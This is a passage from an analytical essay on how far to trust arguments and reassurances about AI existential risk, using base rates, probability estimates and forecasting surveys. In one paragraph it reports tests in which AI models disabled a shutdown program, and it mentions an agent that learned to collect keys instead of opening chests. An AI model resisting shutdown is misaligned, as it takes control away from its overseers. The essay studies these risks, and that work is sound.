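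The conclusion has remained popular anyway. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle, a philosopher, who wrote in a review of Bostrom's book that superintelligent computers are not a real danger because they have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle thought real motivation required consciousness. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI risk, replied that Searle hardly engaged with Bostrom's ideas. This seems fair, since Bostrom's argument requires a system that acts effectively towards some result, and a chess program can do that without being conscious. In Field's survey, 37% of the experts still agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own.

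This reassurance does no better than the arguments for risk on the four points used earlier. "Will", "intention" and "agency" are as vague as "goal", and people disagree about what would count as a counterexample. The agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests looks like one, but a defender could say it was only following the training its programmers set up. Someone who rejects the arguments for risk because their terms are vague should therefore be equally unimpressed by this reassurance.

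The idea that we can switch off a dangerous machine is older still. In a 1951 remark quoted by Wilks (2019), Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he still thought the danger could give us anxiety. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly. The word "always" makes this claim easier to test than Samuel's. The models that disabled a shutdown program in Palisade's tests are some evidence against it, though a person could still have unplugged the computer.

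Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if one of these reassurances is sound and 5% if it is flawed, and there is a 50% chance that it is flawed. The formula then gives a 2.55% chance of catastrophe, about 25 times what the reassurance alone would suggest. It is therefore hard to establish that a risk is small with an argument we only half trust.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that we are in danger because a reassuring argument was flawed. Ord and colleagues describe the safety report for an earlier collider in New York, which had to rule out that the machine would destroy the planet. Part of its case was that natural collisions have been happening for billions of years without destroying stars or planets. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be around to notice if it had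 been destroyed. Their corrected argument put the risk at no more than about one in a trillion per year, lower than the limit of two in a billion from an influential earlier analysis.

### Objections to using base rates

Some critics think that no reference class fits AI risk, because nothing like advanced AI has existed before. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes the use of such probabilities as speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification". This objection is strongest against base rates for events, but it also has some force against base rates for arguments, since we chose philosophy as the reference class by judgement and then guessed how often its arguments fail.

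However, people can't avoid acting on some view of the risk, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their position to that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 without large trials to rely on. We have to use rough and disputed probabilities because we have nothing better, but that is not a reason to trust them very much.

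Giving a range instead of a single figure may help. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One of its six faces has a star, and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6, and we can't calculate it more precisely until we see the other faces. Similarly, the chance that an unrefuted argument from 2014 is flawed could be almost anything in the earlier table. That range is wide, but it still rules out treating twelve years of survival as close to proof.

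Anyone who can examine an argument's steps should do that instead of counting the years it has gone unrefuted, because finding a flaw makes the base rate irrelevant. If we find no flaw, we still need to estimate how likely we were to miss one. Suppose the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed before we read it. Finding no flaw lowers that chance to about 33% if we would notice half of all flaws in arguments like this, but only to about 47% if we would notice a tenth of them.

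Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background knowledge, and the model applies it to the case at hand. They multiply the chances that each part is good enough:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, if the theory is adequate) × P(calculations)

Critics accept the proof of the power-seeking theorem. They doubt the modeling assumption that we can learn how trained systems will behave by considering all the rewards an ideal agent might have. Checking the proof again would therefore add little trust.

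People often check the wrong part of an argument. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who agreed to check a calculation of the chance that a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He said that the arithmetic was apparently correct, but that he didn't know about the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, because nobody could do experiments at such high energies. The man who had given him the work replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics.

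The categories can also be hard to apply. Ord and colleagues themselves attribute the error in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age to a failure of theory, because radioactivity was unknown at the time, but England and colleagues showed that the real problem was his model. The distinction affects how much we can infer from an argument's survival, because critics in 1862 could have questioned Kelvin's model but could not have known about radioactivity.

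Critics also object that defenders keep changing their arguments, so the current versions are newer than they look. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of adjusting their theory, or of keeping it so vague that it fits whatever happens. The point about age is right only for the parts that changed. If someone replaces one premise out of six, the other five keep whatever trust they have earned, while trust in the new premise has to build from the start. Assuming that critics find half of the flaws every 10 years, an argument from 2014 restated in 2022 would have a 50% chance of a flaw if all of the earlier scrutiny still counted and a 64% chance if none did.

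A new version of an argument also gains no trust by surviving an objection it was written to avoid. It has to survive objections that nobody had thought of at the time. But restated arguments are often narrower than the originals. For example, the claim that broad, long-term goals make a system dangerous is less likely to be false than the claim that nearly any goal does. A narrower argument may therefore be less likely to have a flaw to begin with, though its conclusion is also less alarming.

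The most serious objection is that many of these arguments are still in dispute. Experts have published objections, defenders have answered them, and neither side has given way. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The simple calculation treats a disputed argument as unrefuted, which is too generous, though treating it as refuted would be too harsh.

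We can deal with this by asking how often sound and flawed arguments end up in a lasting dispute. If half of each do, a lasting dispute isn't evidence either way, and the chance of a flaw stays at 70% instead of falling to 50%. But suppose critics usually settle the matter when an argument is flawed, so only a quarter of flawed arguments remain in dispute, compared with half of sound ones. The chance then falls to 54%. Philosophers rarely settle such disputes, so the chance is probably closer to 70% for most AI risk arguments.

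The disagreement is partly about timing as well as the arguments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the two groups' forecasts were far apart for the period to 2100 but much closer for the next thousand years. Over the thousand years, the sceptics' median chance that AI would have severe negative effects, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics expected AI to take centuries longer to displace humans as the main force determining what happens. A sceptic could therefore accept much of the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and still think a catastrophe this century very unlikely.
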